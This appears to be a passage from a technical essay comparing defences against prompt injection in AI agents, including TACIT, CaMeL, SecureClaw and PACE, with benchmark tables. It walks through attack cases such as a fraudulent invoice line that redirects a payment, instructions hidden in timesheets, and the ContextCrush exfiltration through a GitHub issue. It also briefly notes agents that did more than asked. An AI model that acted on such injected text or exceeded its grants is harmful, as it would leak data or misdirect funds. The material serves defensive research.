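Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the language. The first, capability safety, means that a program can't make up a capability or hide its need for one from the compiler. The second, capability completeness, means that every effect that matters for safety needs a capability, apart from some that the runtime can contain, such as exceptions. A single print function that needed no capability would be enough to leak the salaries. The third, local purity, means that a type can restrict one computation to a given set of capabilities, or to none, as `map` does.

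The design assumes that the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled code, and the firm's own second model can be trusted. It doesn't assume this of the cloud model that writes the code, which could be actively helping an attacker, or of anything the agent reads.

Full Scala has ways around the checks. For example, a cast makes the compiler treat a value as having another type, and could remove a capability from the record. The model therefore has to write in a restricted form of the language, called safe mode:

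- it can't use unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches;
- it can't use anything from a module named `caps.unsafe`;
- it can't use the `@unchecked` annotation, which suppresses some of the compiler's checks;
- it can't use reflection, which lets a running program inspect itself and call code by name;
- it must compile with capture checking on, including checks on null values and on changes to stored data;
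- it can use global objects and functions only if their own code is safe.

Library authors can exempt a module from these rules by marking it `@assumeSafe`, and are then responsible for showing that it is safe.

According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code repository, TACIT in March 2026 enforced safe mode with a separate program that searched the model's code for forbidden patterns, because the compiler's safe mode described in the paper was still in development. Such a search catches only the patterns on its list, so it supports a weaker guarantee than a type system does. The later instructions list the compiler's safe mode as on by default.

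The proofs are also incomplete. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds one for an extension that sorts capabilities into kinds. Odersky and colleagues write that a further proof is needed to show that safe mode provides its stated guarantees. They also exclude timing leaks, in which a program reveals a secret by how long it takes to run. The compiler can't check outside commands that the program starts, such as `git`.

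### TACIT's experiments

The main experiment tested whether an agent would leak secrets while working on a sample software project with a folder of access keys, a database and confidential documents. Odersky and colleagues paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected instructions, for 120 trials. The injections included notes in code comments, fake error messages and ready-made code for reading the secrets. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets, either openly or while posing as someone with authority. The researchers ran each trial once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text.

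| Model | Secrets | No leak, 120 injection trials | No leak, 11 malicious requests | Task completed, 120 injection trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 100% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain | 97.5% | 27.3% | 88.3% |

The perfect scores confirm that the wrapper works, but they were likely because a trial counted as a leak only if secret text appeared in the agent's output, which the wrapper prevents. The completion rates are more informative because some tasks required the agent to process secrets, such as summarizing an incident report or removing names from employee reviews. The models did this without reading the documents. Sonnet's lower score with plain text may come from the test's limits on time and turns, or from its tendency to stop and warn the user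 when it detected an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also tested whether agents perform worse when they write Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, they ran every task 10 times with ordinary tool calls and 10 times with TACIT. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent had to fix 300 real software faults.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
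| τ²-bench airline, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench airline, DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench retail, gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench retail, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench retail, DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The differences are small, and the loss on SWE-bench Lite is five tasks out of 300. The gains on τ²-bench probably have little to do with capabilities. Odersky and colleagues attribute them to clearly typed results and the compiler's error messages. The airline tools also take plain strings, such as a reservation number, and return unwrapped data. These benchmarks therefore show that models can write typed Scala, while the evidence that they can work with wrapped data comes from the leak tests.

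### The cost of using it

A shared library of about 1,000 lines provides the wrapper and the basic capabilities, and its author needs to understand capture checking. Each new set of tools needs a description in Scala. The descriptions for the airline and retail tools were a few hundred lines each, about as long as the JSON schemas they replaced. A language model can help write them, but a person should review them before the agent runs.

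Compiling a typical piece of code takes less than a second. *What's in the Box* (2025) found that capture checking took under 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs in the τ²-bench runs failed to compile at first, and the models usually fixed them in one or two attempts.

Capture checking is still experimental, and in March TACIT depended on nightly builds of the compiler, which can change daily. The host's developer also has to turn off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the network. If Claude Code can still use its own shell, for instance, the model can read the payroll without going through the compiler.

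In *LACUNA*, a later paper from the same group (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a developer leaves a gap in a Scala program by writing something like `agent[Double]("apply tax to the price")`. When the program reaches that line, the model writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it there. The new code can use only the variables and tools available at that point, so the developer sets the agent's permissions by deciding where to put the gap.

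The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns the wrong type of value. The compiler rejects the code before the subtraction runs, so the balance doesn't change. An ordinary Python program would change the balance before failing. LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks, about as many as the benchmark's standard agent.

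### Two models, one of which never reads the mail

CaMeL takes a different approach, which began with a blog post by Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The post proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. When it summarizes an email, the host stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can ask the host to display `$email-summary-1` without reading it, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the privileged model. TACIT's second model serves a similar purpose.

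The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identifies a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the notes of their last meeting. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the attacker's text.

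CaMeL was their answer. Willison (2025) describes it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the assistant reads anything. If an employee asks the assistant to have the paper supplier resend an invoice, using the address in the supplier's last email, the program might look like this in simplified notation:

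```
email   = get_last_email("paper supplier")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the reply address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, body="Please resend your invoice.")
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, such as that `address` came from `email`, and that `email` came from outside the firm. Before it runs `send_email`, it checks a policy, which might allow any recipient the firm already trusts and require the user's approval for others.

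The plan is fixed before any hostile text arrives. Text in an email can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a step. This holds even if injected instructions can easily fool the models, because the privileged model never sees the email. Willison also points out that the quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's own computer, which improves privacy because the company that runs the privileged model need not see the mail.

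A fixed plan suits some requests poorly. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, an example from Progent, the privileged model has to plan the steps without seeing the list. The DeepMind researchers also admit that somebody must write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

### Labels that CaMeL calls capabilities

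In CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", capabilities are labels that the interpreter attaches to values to record where each value came from and who may read it. They aren't references to anything, and holding a labelled value doesn't permit a program to do anything. The program still calls `send_email` by name and passes the address as a string. The host still holds the authority to send mail, and the policy can use a label only as a reason to refuse the call.

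| Question | TACIT's file-system object | CaMeL's label |
|---|---|---|
| What does the program use to designate the resource? | The object for a directory, plus a path | The tool's name and its arguments |
| Whose authority does the action use? | The object's, within the server's settings | The host's |
| Can the program forge it? | No, if the compiler's checks are sound | No, because the interpreter attaches it |
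| Can a holder narrow it? | Yes, by passing on the object for a single file | There is no permission to narrow |
| When does it end? | When its block returns | When the value leaves the interpreter |

The last row matters when a value returns to a conversation. Odersky and colleagues argue that labels disappear once text enters a model's input, since the input is only a string of words. TACIT avoids this by never showing the model the wrapped text. Odersky and colleagues also note that CaMeL's programs can't define their own functions, while TACIT's can use nearly all of Scala. These criticisms come from a competitor, but later work on CaMeL supports the one about lost labels.

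### CaMeL's results, then and since

The original tests used AgentDojo, as did those of Progent and AgentCap. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on the same four groups of tasks, with two of the models from CaMeL's evaluation, and published the results side by side. The figures are the share of user tasks that each system completed:

| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
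| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Both systems stopped every attack with Gemini and all but one of 963 with o4-mini-high. TACIT's one failure was arguably a scoring error, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel. Odersky and colleagues call the task completion rates comparable. That is fair for Gemini except on the travel tasks, where CaMeL failed almost completely. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed more tasks in every group and led by nearly 29 percentage points on the workspace tasks.

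Both models date from 2025, and later tests of CaMeL have had more mixed results. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own injections, found that few succeeded against CaMeL on newer models. But *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that falsify data rather than give instructions. It reports that with GPT-5.2, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL, 25.0% with CaMeL but no policies, 23.1% with ordinary policies, and never in CaMeL's strict mode.

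The split between two models only halved the success rate of these attacks, and ordinary policies added little. In strict mode, the interpreter also treats a value as untrusted if outside text only influenced which branch of the program produced it. The same paper cautions that complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a benchmark.

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which one CaMeL agent calls another as a tool. They found that text the first agent treats as untrusted can reach the second as part of its instructions and change the second agent's plan. The system as a whole then no longer keeps to a plan based on the user's request, even though each agent follows its own rules.

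Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. The second agent's privileged model reads only the instructions, and its program handles the data without showing it to that model. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers also built an attack to exploit the gap, which is stronger evidence for it than the small drop from 0.2% to zero. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so the attack success rates measure only whether an attacker could change the plan.

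### The altered invoice in both systems

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier's invoice, which contains the fraudster's line with a new account number. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program without seeing the invoice:

```
invoice = read_file("paper-09.pdf")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should we pay?", invoice)
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", invoice)
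send_payment(account=account, amount=amount)
```

The quarantined model reads the fraudster's line and returns the fraudster's account. The program then makes one payment, as planned, so the fixed plan doesn't prevent the fraud. The labels can help, because the interpreter has recorded that `account` came from an emailed invoice. A policy for `send_payment` can refuse any payee that didn't come from the user or the firm's own records. Without such a policy, the payment goes through. AgentCap applied a similar test to single tool calls.

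The policy can't reject every outside value, because the total also comes from the invoice and the firm would be unable to pay any bill. It has to treat the account and the total differently, for example by requiring a trusted account and allowing any total up to 2,000. A better plan would take the account from the firm's records, as the payment tool bound to one supplier did.

With TACIT, the outcome depends on whether the firm marks invoices as secret. If it doesn't, the model reads the invoice and may act on the fraudster's line by writing a `sendMoney` call with the fraudster's account number. The compiler accepts the program because the account number is a string, `sendMoney` takes a string, and the type doesn't record where the string came from.

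In their version of AgentDojo's banking tasks, Odersky and colleagues did wrap the files that the agent reads. The model then never sees the fraudster's line, and it has to ask another model for the account:

```
val account = readFile("paper-09.txt").map { text =>
  prompt("Which account should we pay? " + text)
}
sendMoney(account, 1840, "October invoice", "2026-10-07")
```

The compiler rejects the last line because `account` is wrapped and `sendMoney` takes a plain string. But the model could try to move the payment inside the braces, where the account is a plain string. If the developer has declared that `sendMoney` uses a capability, the function inside the braces is no longer pure and the compiler rejects it. Otherwise, the payment could go through. The instructions that Odersky and colleagues gave the model mention side effects inside such functions, so a developer shouldn't assume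 that the wrapper prevents them.

The wrapper wasn't designed for this problem. According to the project's instructions, it "protects confidentiality, not integrity". Their example is an agent that overwrites a secret file with its own content, which TACIT allows unless a setting forbids it. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding run-time checks to the capability library, and a developer could use that library to offer an object that can pay only the account on file.

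TACIT and CaMeL differ less if the fraudster uses the line to ask for the payroll totals instead of a payment. TACIT keeps the payroll wrapped, so the model can't put the figures into an ordinary email. In CaMeL, the privileged model never receives the line, so nothing prompts it to open the payroll file. If another task needs the payroll, the label on its contents lists who may read them, and a policy can stop an email to anyone else.

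## Whether a model that emits only text can hold a reference

An object that can pay only the account on file would stop the fraudster in both systems. But a language model can't hold such an object, because it only receives and emits text. It has to refer to a payee with a string. The model can miscopy that string or make one up, and other people can copy it from a log or an email.

Designers disagree about what follows from this. MCP's maintainers call a handle a name and want the server to check who is using it. Portico, the system that withdrew a coding agent's permissions, instead treats the model's string as a way to pick out a permission the agent already has. Unix file descriptors are a precedent, since a Unix program passes the kernel only a number. The program and the kernel's table jointly hold the reference, and a model and its host can do the same, though only with some kinds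 of string.

### Four representations

Suppose the firm wants its assistant to be able to pay the paper supplier at the account on file. The host can give the model:

- an unguessable string, which the accounting server accepts from anyone;
- a string that the server accepts from only one authenticated holder;
- a short index, such as `2`, into a table that the host keeps for this conversation;
- a variable, such as `paperSupplier`, for use in a program that the model writes.

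| | Unguessable string | String tied to one holder | Index into the conversation's table | Variable in a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone forge it? | Only by a lucky guess | Only with a lucky guess and the holder's login | Anyone can type it, but it reaches only what the conversation already has | No; an unknown name refers to nothing |
| What can a thief do with a copy? | Everything the holder can | Nothing without the holder's login | Nothing outside the conversation | Nothing outside the program |
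| Can the holder pass it on? | Yes, to anyone, without the server's knowledge | Only if the server issues another | Only if the host adds it to another table | Yes, to other parts of the program |
| How can the giver revoke it? | By cancelling the string for everyone who has it | By cancelling it for that holder | By deleting the entry | By ending the program or using a forwarding object |

The unguessable string is a bearer token and the simplest option to set up. Boebert's argument about permissions stored as data applies fully to a model's context, where permissions and data are both text.

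*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties the string to a holder. When a tool returns a confidential invoice, a trusted gateway stores it where the model can't reach it. The model gets a reference ID and a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. The gateway records who may use the ID, so a stranger who receives it by email can't use it. It also records the permitted session, the expiry time, the invoice version and the outside destinations where the invoice may be sent. The model can put the ID in a later call to send the invoice to an approver. A separate program, the only one that can contact the mail service, checks the request and then replaces the ID with the invoice.

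Ma and Schmid tested this design against an agent wholly under an attacker's control, which tampered with approvals, replayed old ones and mixed up sessions. SecureClaw refused all 25 attacks and accepted all four legitimate requests, though the researchers devised the attacks themselves. In a separate comparison with 24 attacked scenarios per setup, secrets leaked through messages between agents in five scenarios without the IDs and in none with them. *CapSeal* (2026) takes a similar approach to passwords and keys. It ties each permission to a session, and the agent never receives the credential itself.

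When the model emits an index, the host determines what it refers to. The number `2` can refer to the paper supplier in one conversation and to something else, or nothing, in another. To give a subagent access to the supplier, the host adds an entry to the subagent's own table, and it can later delete that entry without affecting any other agent's table.

A variable's name is also just text, and the programming language's scope rules take the place of the table. In an example from Odersky and colleagues, the model's program starts with `docs`, a database of contracts, and `out`, a file for its analysis. If the model writes `payroll`, which isn't in scope, the program doesn't compile.

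A program can also pass `out` to one function and withhold it from another. A conversation can't separate references this way, because all the text the model reads can influence which entry it picks. Someone who hides an instruction in a tool description can refer to supplier 2 as easily as the user can. Withholding a reference works only if programmers pass references individually. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the classical object-capability model would forbid their example, because `docs` and `out` are global and any function in the program can use them.

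### The odds of a lucky guess

Ma and Schmid give a bound on the chance of guessing a handle. If an attacker makes q guesses, N handles are live, and each handle has κ random bits, then

P(at least one hit) ≤ q × N / 2^κ

Each guess hits one of the N live handles with probability N / 2^κ, and summing over q guesses gives the bound. The bound assumes that the server's refusals don't help the attacker improve the next guess.

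Suppose a server has a million live handles of 128 bits each, and an attacker makes 1,000 guesses a second for a year. That is about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ guesses, so the chance of even one hit is at most

(3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁶) / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 9 × 10⁻²³

or about one in 10²². If the server had instead numbered its handles from 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker's first guess would work, and the attacker could go through all of them in 17 minutes.

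Real tools use both predictable and random identifiers. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists the identifiers that deployed tools show to agents. Ticket and issue numbers are usually counters, while some message and database identifiers contain the creation time, which an attacker may be able to estimate. Other identifiers, such as version 4 UUIDs, are mostly random. A server that uses counters has to check who is calling, because callers can guess valid numbers.

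An index doesn't need such protection. If the host's table has three suppliers, numbered 1 to 3, a fraudster can easily guess a valid number and write "pay supplier 2" in an invoice. But the number works only in this conversation, and the assistant could already pay all three suppliers. The fraudster may still influence which one gets paid, but can't add another supplier to the table.

As with readable supplier names, this holds only if the host looks up the number in the conversation's own table. The host also shouldn't reuse numbers. If the paper supplier was number 2 and the host removes it and gives that number to the landlord, an old note about paying supplier 2 now refers to the landlord. Cap'n Web avoids this by never reusing a number during a connection.

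### How reliably models copy identifiers

Much of the advice against showing models random strings is based on older models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reported, without giving figures, that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from 0, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations. Since a later call may need the real identifier, Anthropic suggests that a tool offer both a detailed reply with identifiers and a concise one without them. In its Slack example, the detailed reply takes 206 tokens and the concise one takes 72.

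Hale, whose employer Boundary makes a toolkit for getting structured output from models, tested Claude Haiku with UUIDs in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*. The model had to sort 200 items into 100 groups, each labelled with a UUID. It averaged 48.5 errors, compared with 5.5 when a program replaced the UUIDs with small integers before the request and restored them afterwards. The errors included dropped groups and wrong counts as well as misspelled identifiers. Hale ran each version only twice, and the two UUID runs had 29 and 68 errors. With half as many items and groups, the difference disappeared. Opus 4, a larger model from 2025, reached 80% accuracy with UUIDs and 100% with integers.

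A user on OpenAI's developer forum posted an example of such an error in *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*. The model had to copy this identifier:

`8dbe6430-8164-473a-abf5-333181908ab1`

GPT-4.1-mini wrote `908abf5` at the end of the identifier instead of `908ab1`. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often copy by matching the last few characters they wrote to an earlier place in their input and continuing from there. This may explain the error. After writing `ab`, GPT-4.1-mini could have continued from either of two places in the identifier, and it seems to have picked the wrong one.

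Newer models are much better at this. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied random strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters almost flawlessly. A UUID, at 36 characters, is near the short end of that range. The models failed mainly on long runs of repeated letters, which a random handle is very unlikely to contain. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) also reports failures by current models, but on strings made of only two symbols, in which the same short patterns recur.

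Guo and colleagues' test was easier in some ways than an agent's work. Each request contained one string and asked only for a copy, while an agent may have dozens of similar identifiers in its context. The researchers also ran only 50 trials per length, so even 50 perfect copies would be consistent with an error rate of almost 6%.

Models still make mistakes when copying longer strings. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested models on multi-line imitation security keys. Three frontier models copied them exactly 78.4%, 81.2% and 99.2% of the time. When models failed, they tended to substitute a plausible token partway through or continue past the end. A 128-bit handle is shorter than one line of such a key, so the risk is probably lower for handles than these figures suggest. The figures are more relevant to signed tokens, which can be long.

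The chance of an error also grows with the number of identifiers a model has to copy. If it copies each one correctly with probability q, it copies all N correctly with probability q^N. At 99% each, an assistant paying thirty bills would get every handle right only 74% of the time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline when 11 open models copied lists of long decimal numbers into code. About 41% of runs were perfect with 100 numbers, and none were with 300 or 500. Some models stopped early or left out the numbers entirely, so miscopied digits don't explain all the failures. A program that loops over a list of objects avoids this problem because the model never copies the individual references.

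Models also invent identifiers. *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors* (Bhayani, 2026) argues that a model filling in a UUID often produces something that only looks like one. This seems most likely when the real identifier is no longer in the model's context. The server will reject an invented UUID, but an invented readable code may well match a real one. In *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026), models had to send a language code to a translation tool, and none sent a supported code more than three-quarters of the time. For Komi-Zyrian, whose code is `kpv`, their attempts included `kv`, `kom`, `kz` and `kmz`.

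Readable names have another disadvantage, according to tianpan.co's *The Pointer Your Agent Mistook for a Value*. A model that receives a file name may answer questions about the document from its name, without opening it. A random string would make this mistake less likely, though the post offers no measurements.

### Short names for the model, long strings for the server

A server on an open network is safest with long random strings, while models probably do best with a few short, distinct names. The host can satisfy both by translating between them:

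```
table = {}

def grant(name, handle, allowed):
    if name in table:
        raise Error("name already in use")
    table[name] = (handle, allowed)

def run(call):
    entry = table.get(call.arguments["supplier"])
    if entry is None:
        return "no such supplier"
    handle, allowed = entry
    if call.name not in allowed:
        return "not allowed for this supplier"
    return server.call(call.name, handle,
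                       call.arguments["amount"])
```

The model writes `northern-paper`, and the host looks up that name in a table and sends the server the matching 128-bit handle, which never enters the model's context. Hale's program does the same translation to improve accuracy. The table adds security when the host lists only the suppliers the model may use in this conversation.

Names are safer than numbers because a mistyped name rarely matches another entry. If the model gets a digit wrong, the number can match another real entry, as with pull request numbers, and the host then pays the wrong supplier without returning an error. A mistake in `northern-paper` almost always produces a name that isn't in the table, so the host returns an error. The host can also list the current names in the tool's schema, as it could with approved account numbers, but the model can still choose the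 wrong one.

LLMUID, a specification on GitHub, instead defines identifiers that a program can repair after a copying error or recognize as too damaged to use. This could help where no host keeps a table, but it wouldn't by itself stop a thief from using an accurate copy.

Names assigned locally like this are petnames, as in Endo's plan for an agent. They can be readable and safe, but outsiders shouldn't choose them. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which a remote agent announces a display name that matches the name of an agent the host already knows. The host's software replaces the old entry, and calls meant for the known agent go to the remote one. A host that took supplier names from invoices would be vulnerable to the same attack. It should take the names from the firm's own records and refuse duplicates, as `grant` does above.

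SecureClaw makes a similar substitution in its summaries, replacing account numbers, email addresses and web addresses with short tokens. In 12 test pairs that differed only in a bank account number, the model's summary was identical both times. The model can therefore refer to an account without seeing its number. But the fraudster's account would get a token too, so the host still has to decide which accounts the assistant may pay.

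The host has to keep the table for as long as the conversation lasts. An MCP handle in a saved chat can still work later, but `northern-paper` refers to nothing unless the host saved the table too. When the firm's host delegates work to another company's agent, the other host can't look anything up in the firm's table, so the two hosts still need a string that works between them, such as a macaroon or a handle tied to the second agent.

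### Whether binding brings back identity checks

A server can tie a handle to one holder only if it can identify the caller. A supporter of capabilities could object that this brings back the access list, when the aim was for the reference itself to grant permission.

The objection is fair when the server ties handles to a person. If all of an employee's agents log in as that employee, a handle copied from one conversation works in the others, because the server can't tell the agents apart. If each agent has its own identity, an agent can't just pass its handle to a subagent. It has to ask the server for another one, as with token exchange.

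Even so, a bound handle does more than an access list. When the misled assistant asked for the payroll file by name, the server returned it because the employee was allowed to read it. With bound handles, the assistant would need a handle to the payroll file as well as the employee's login. In Ma and Schmid's words, their IDs "are not ambient authorities for the model". The benefit disappears if the server also accepts file names under the same login.

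Unix also relies on a form of identity, because the kernel has to identify the calling process to look up a file descriptor in the right table. That identity grants the process nothing beyond what the table contains. A host can likewise select a table by identifying the conversation a tool call came from, and it needs no login because it runs the conversation. The objection therefore has little force against a table kept for each conversation.

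### An experiment to decide between the designs

The design determines who can use a leaked copy of a reference and how the giver can revoke it, and both can be tested without a model. It is still uncertain how often models pick the right reference and write it correctly. Hale's test is a start because it changed only the identifiers, but its task involved no permissions and no attacker.

A better experiment would have a model make the same payments, with the same permissions, under each of the four representations. It would vary the number of suppliers, perhaps from 3 to 300, and how similar their identifiers look. Some conversations would be long enough for the host to summarize them partway through. Others would include a planted instruction that mentions a different supplier's name, number or handle. For each call, the researchers would record whether the payment went to the intended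 supplier, went to another permitted supplier, or failed with an error from the host. Payments to the wrong supplier matter most because they may go unnoticed.

The researchers would also need to log what the model wrote and what the tool received. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that the software between coding agents and the shell had altered 10.0% of the calls exposed to such changes, so some apparent copying errors may come from that software. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 calls without an error.

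If current models use long random strings as reliably as short names, even with hundreds of similar strings in context, leakage is the only reason to use a table. A server that ties handles to a conversation could then do without one. If models pay the wrong supplier more often when given numbers than when given names, hosts should use petnames. A sandbox would be worth the extra work if variables led to fewer wrong payments than a table when the planted instruction names another permitted supplier.

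## What references do not stop, and who decides what to grant

A reference limits what a misled agent can reach, whether the host represents it as a string, a table entry or a variable. The agent can still do what an attacker asks within that limit. The protection therefore depends on how much access the host grants, and somebody has to decide that for each task.

### What injected text can reach

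Suppose an employee asks the assistant to work out October's payroll total and email it to the firm's accountant. The host gives the model's program one object that reads the payroll folder and another that sends mail. The folder contains a contractor's timesheet, in which the contractor has hidden an instruction.

If the instruction is to pay the contractor a bonus, the attack fails because the program has no object for the bank. The timesheet can contain the bank's name, the firm's account number and a convincing reason, but none of these is a reference. A weak model therefore gets the same protection as a strong one. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* makes the same argument about credentials: an agent can't misuse one that isn't in its context, however it reasons.

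An attack that tells the program to email everyone's salary to the contractor can succeed because the program properly holds both objects needed to do it, as in the payroll example that introduced TACIT and CaMeL. A general payment object is a risk even on its own because it doesn't restrict who gets paid.

Giving an agent both private data and a way to send it out has caused real incidents. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes one called ContextCrush, in which a coding agent fetched documentation from a poisoned library and received hidden instructions to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. The article reports on a whitepaper by Noma Security, which sells security products. Noma found that half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted text and had access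 to sensitive data.

An agent can also go too far without an attacker. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, several software practitioners described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace.

### Narrower references and separate contexts

A capability programmer would argue that the host should never have given the model a whole mailbox. An object that can only email the accountant would have been enough, and the contractor's instruction couldn't have redirected its emails. The model might still send the accountant every salary instead of the total. If the payroll object returned only the total, the model would have no individual salaries to send.

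*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a grant can be narrowed, including the tools an agent sees, the arguments it may use, the data it gets back and the authority it passes to a subagent. The accountant's object narrows an argument, and the payroll total narrows the data. Somebody has to write both objects and know beforehand that the task involves an accountant and a total.

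The host could instead give the payroll folder to one agent and the mailbox to another, so that neither model holds both. But the first agent still has to send the total to the second, and if it does so as ordinary text, the contractor's instruction can make it add the salaries and an address to send them to. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in a company may combine in this way, so that designers can find the arrangements that need approval or a redesign.

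The separation works better if the host lets only a number through. A whole number from 0 to 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,001) ≈ 16.6 bits, which is too little for a list of salaries or a useful instruction. A misled agent could still send one person's salary instead of the total, and more salaries if the host allowed repeated messages. But many tasks need more than a number. An agent that answers a customer's complaint has to read private records and write a letter about them.

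Noyan proposes that company policy ban dangerous combinations of permissions. By Noma's count, a ban on combining external communication with untrusted text and sensitive data would rule out half of the servers that can communicate externally. Reviewing combinations is more work than reviewing single grants, since ten references form 45 pairs.

### Tracking where values came from

If the agent has to hold both objects, the host can check where a value came from before letting a program use it. CaMeL did this with labels, and AgentCap did it with rules about sources. In *ToolFence* (2026), a payment grant can require the recipient to appear word for word in the user's request. If the agent needs something outside its original grant, a second model decides whether to allow it. This second model receives a description of the arguments that includes their required sources but not the proposed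 account number.

An employee who types "pay the paper supplier" hasn't given an account number, so the grant would have to allow one from a named tool, such as a lookup in the firm's supplier records. That check fails if the model can edit the records, as it could with `update_supplier`.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine source tracking with a check against the user's request. PACE makes its decision just before a tool runs, when the exact arguments are known. For the altered invoice, it would work roughly like this:

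1. PACE freezes the model's call to `send_payment` and records the source of each argument. The account and the amount both came from an emailed invoice.
2. A path check looks for a route from untrusted or confidential data to a harmful effect. If there is one, the check proposes a way to cut it.
3. An authority check compares the call's effects with permissions that PACE derived from the user's request alone. It covers budgets, confidentiality, lasting effects and delegation, among other things.
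4. PACE combines the results, runs or refuses the call, and records what happened for use in later checks.

The path check can cut the route by blocking the call or by neutralizing every suspect argument. If blocking costs b and neutralizing suspect argument i costs cᵢ, the cheapest cut costs

min(b, Σ cᵢ)

In practice the second option is rarely available. Removing an argument doesn't help if the model made the call only because of the invoice's text, and PACE treats this as possible unless the developer declares otherwise. The path check therefore usually blocks the call. It would also block a legitimate payment, because a legitimate invoice's total comes from an email too.

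To avoid this, the version that Li and colleagues tested lets the authority check restore a blocked call. A restored call loses the paper's formal guarantee that the route from suspect data to the effect is cut. A stricter version keeps the guarantee, but the experiments didn't include it.

### PACE's results

Li and colleagues used eight benchmarks and three models. The table shows some of their results, each from the most successful group of attacks for that benchmark and model.

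| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with PACE | Task score, without → with PACE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% → 0.0% | 62.59% → 59.67% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.84% → 5.09% | 75.68% → 75.25% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% → 8.11% | 73.77% → 72.05% |
| AgentDyn, gpt-5.6-luna | 19.5% → 0.0% | 74.82% → 73.57% |
| InjecAgent (enhanced), gpt-5.6-luna | 50.5% → 30.77% | Not measured |

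In 79 comparisons with other defences, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. These rankings depend partly on how well the researchers adapted the other systems. When they tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with gpt-5.6-luna, 36.09% of the attacks in its worst group succeeded, far more than in the earlier evaluations.

Li and colleagues also switched PACE's parts on and off in 1,167 cases with Qwen:

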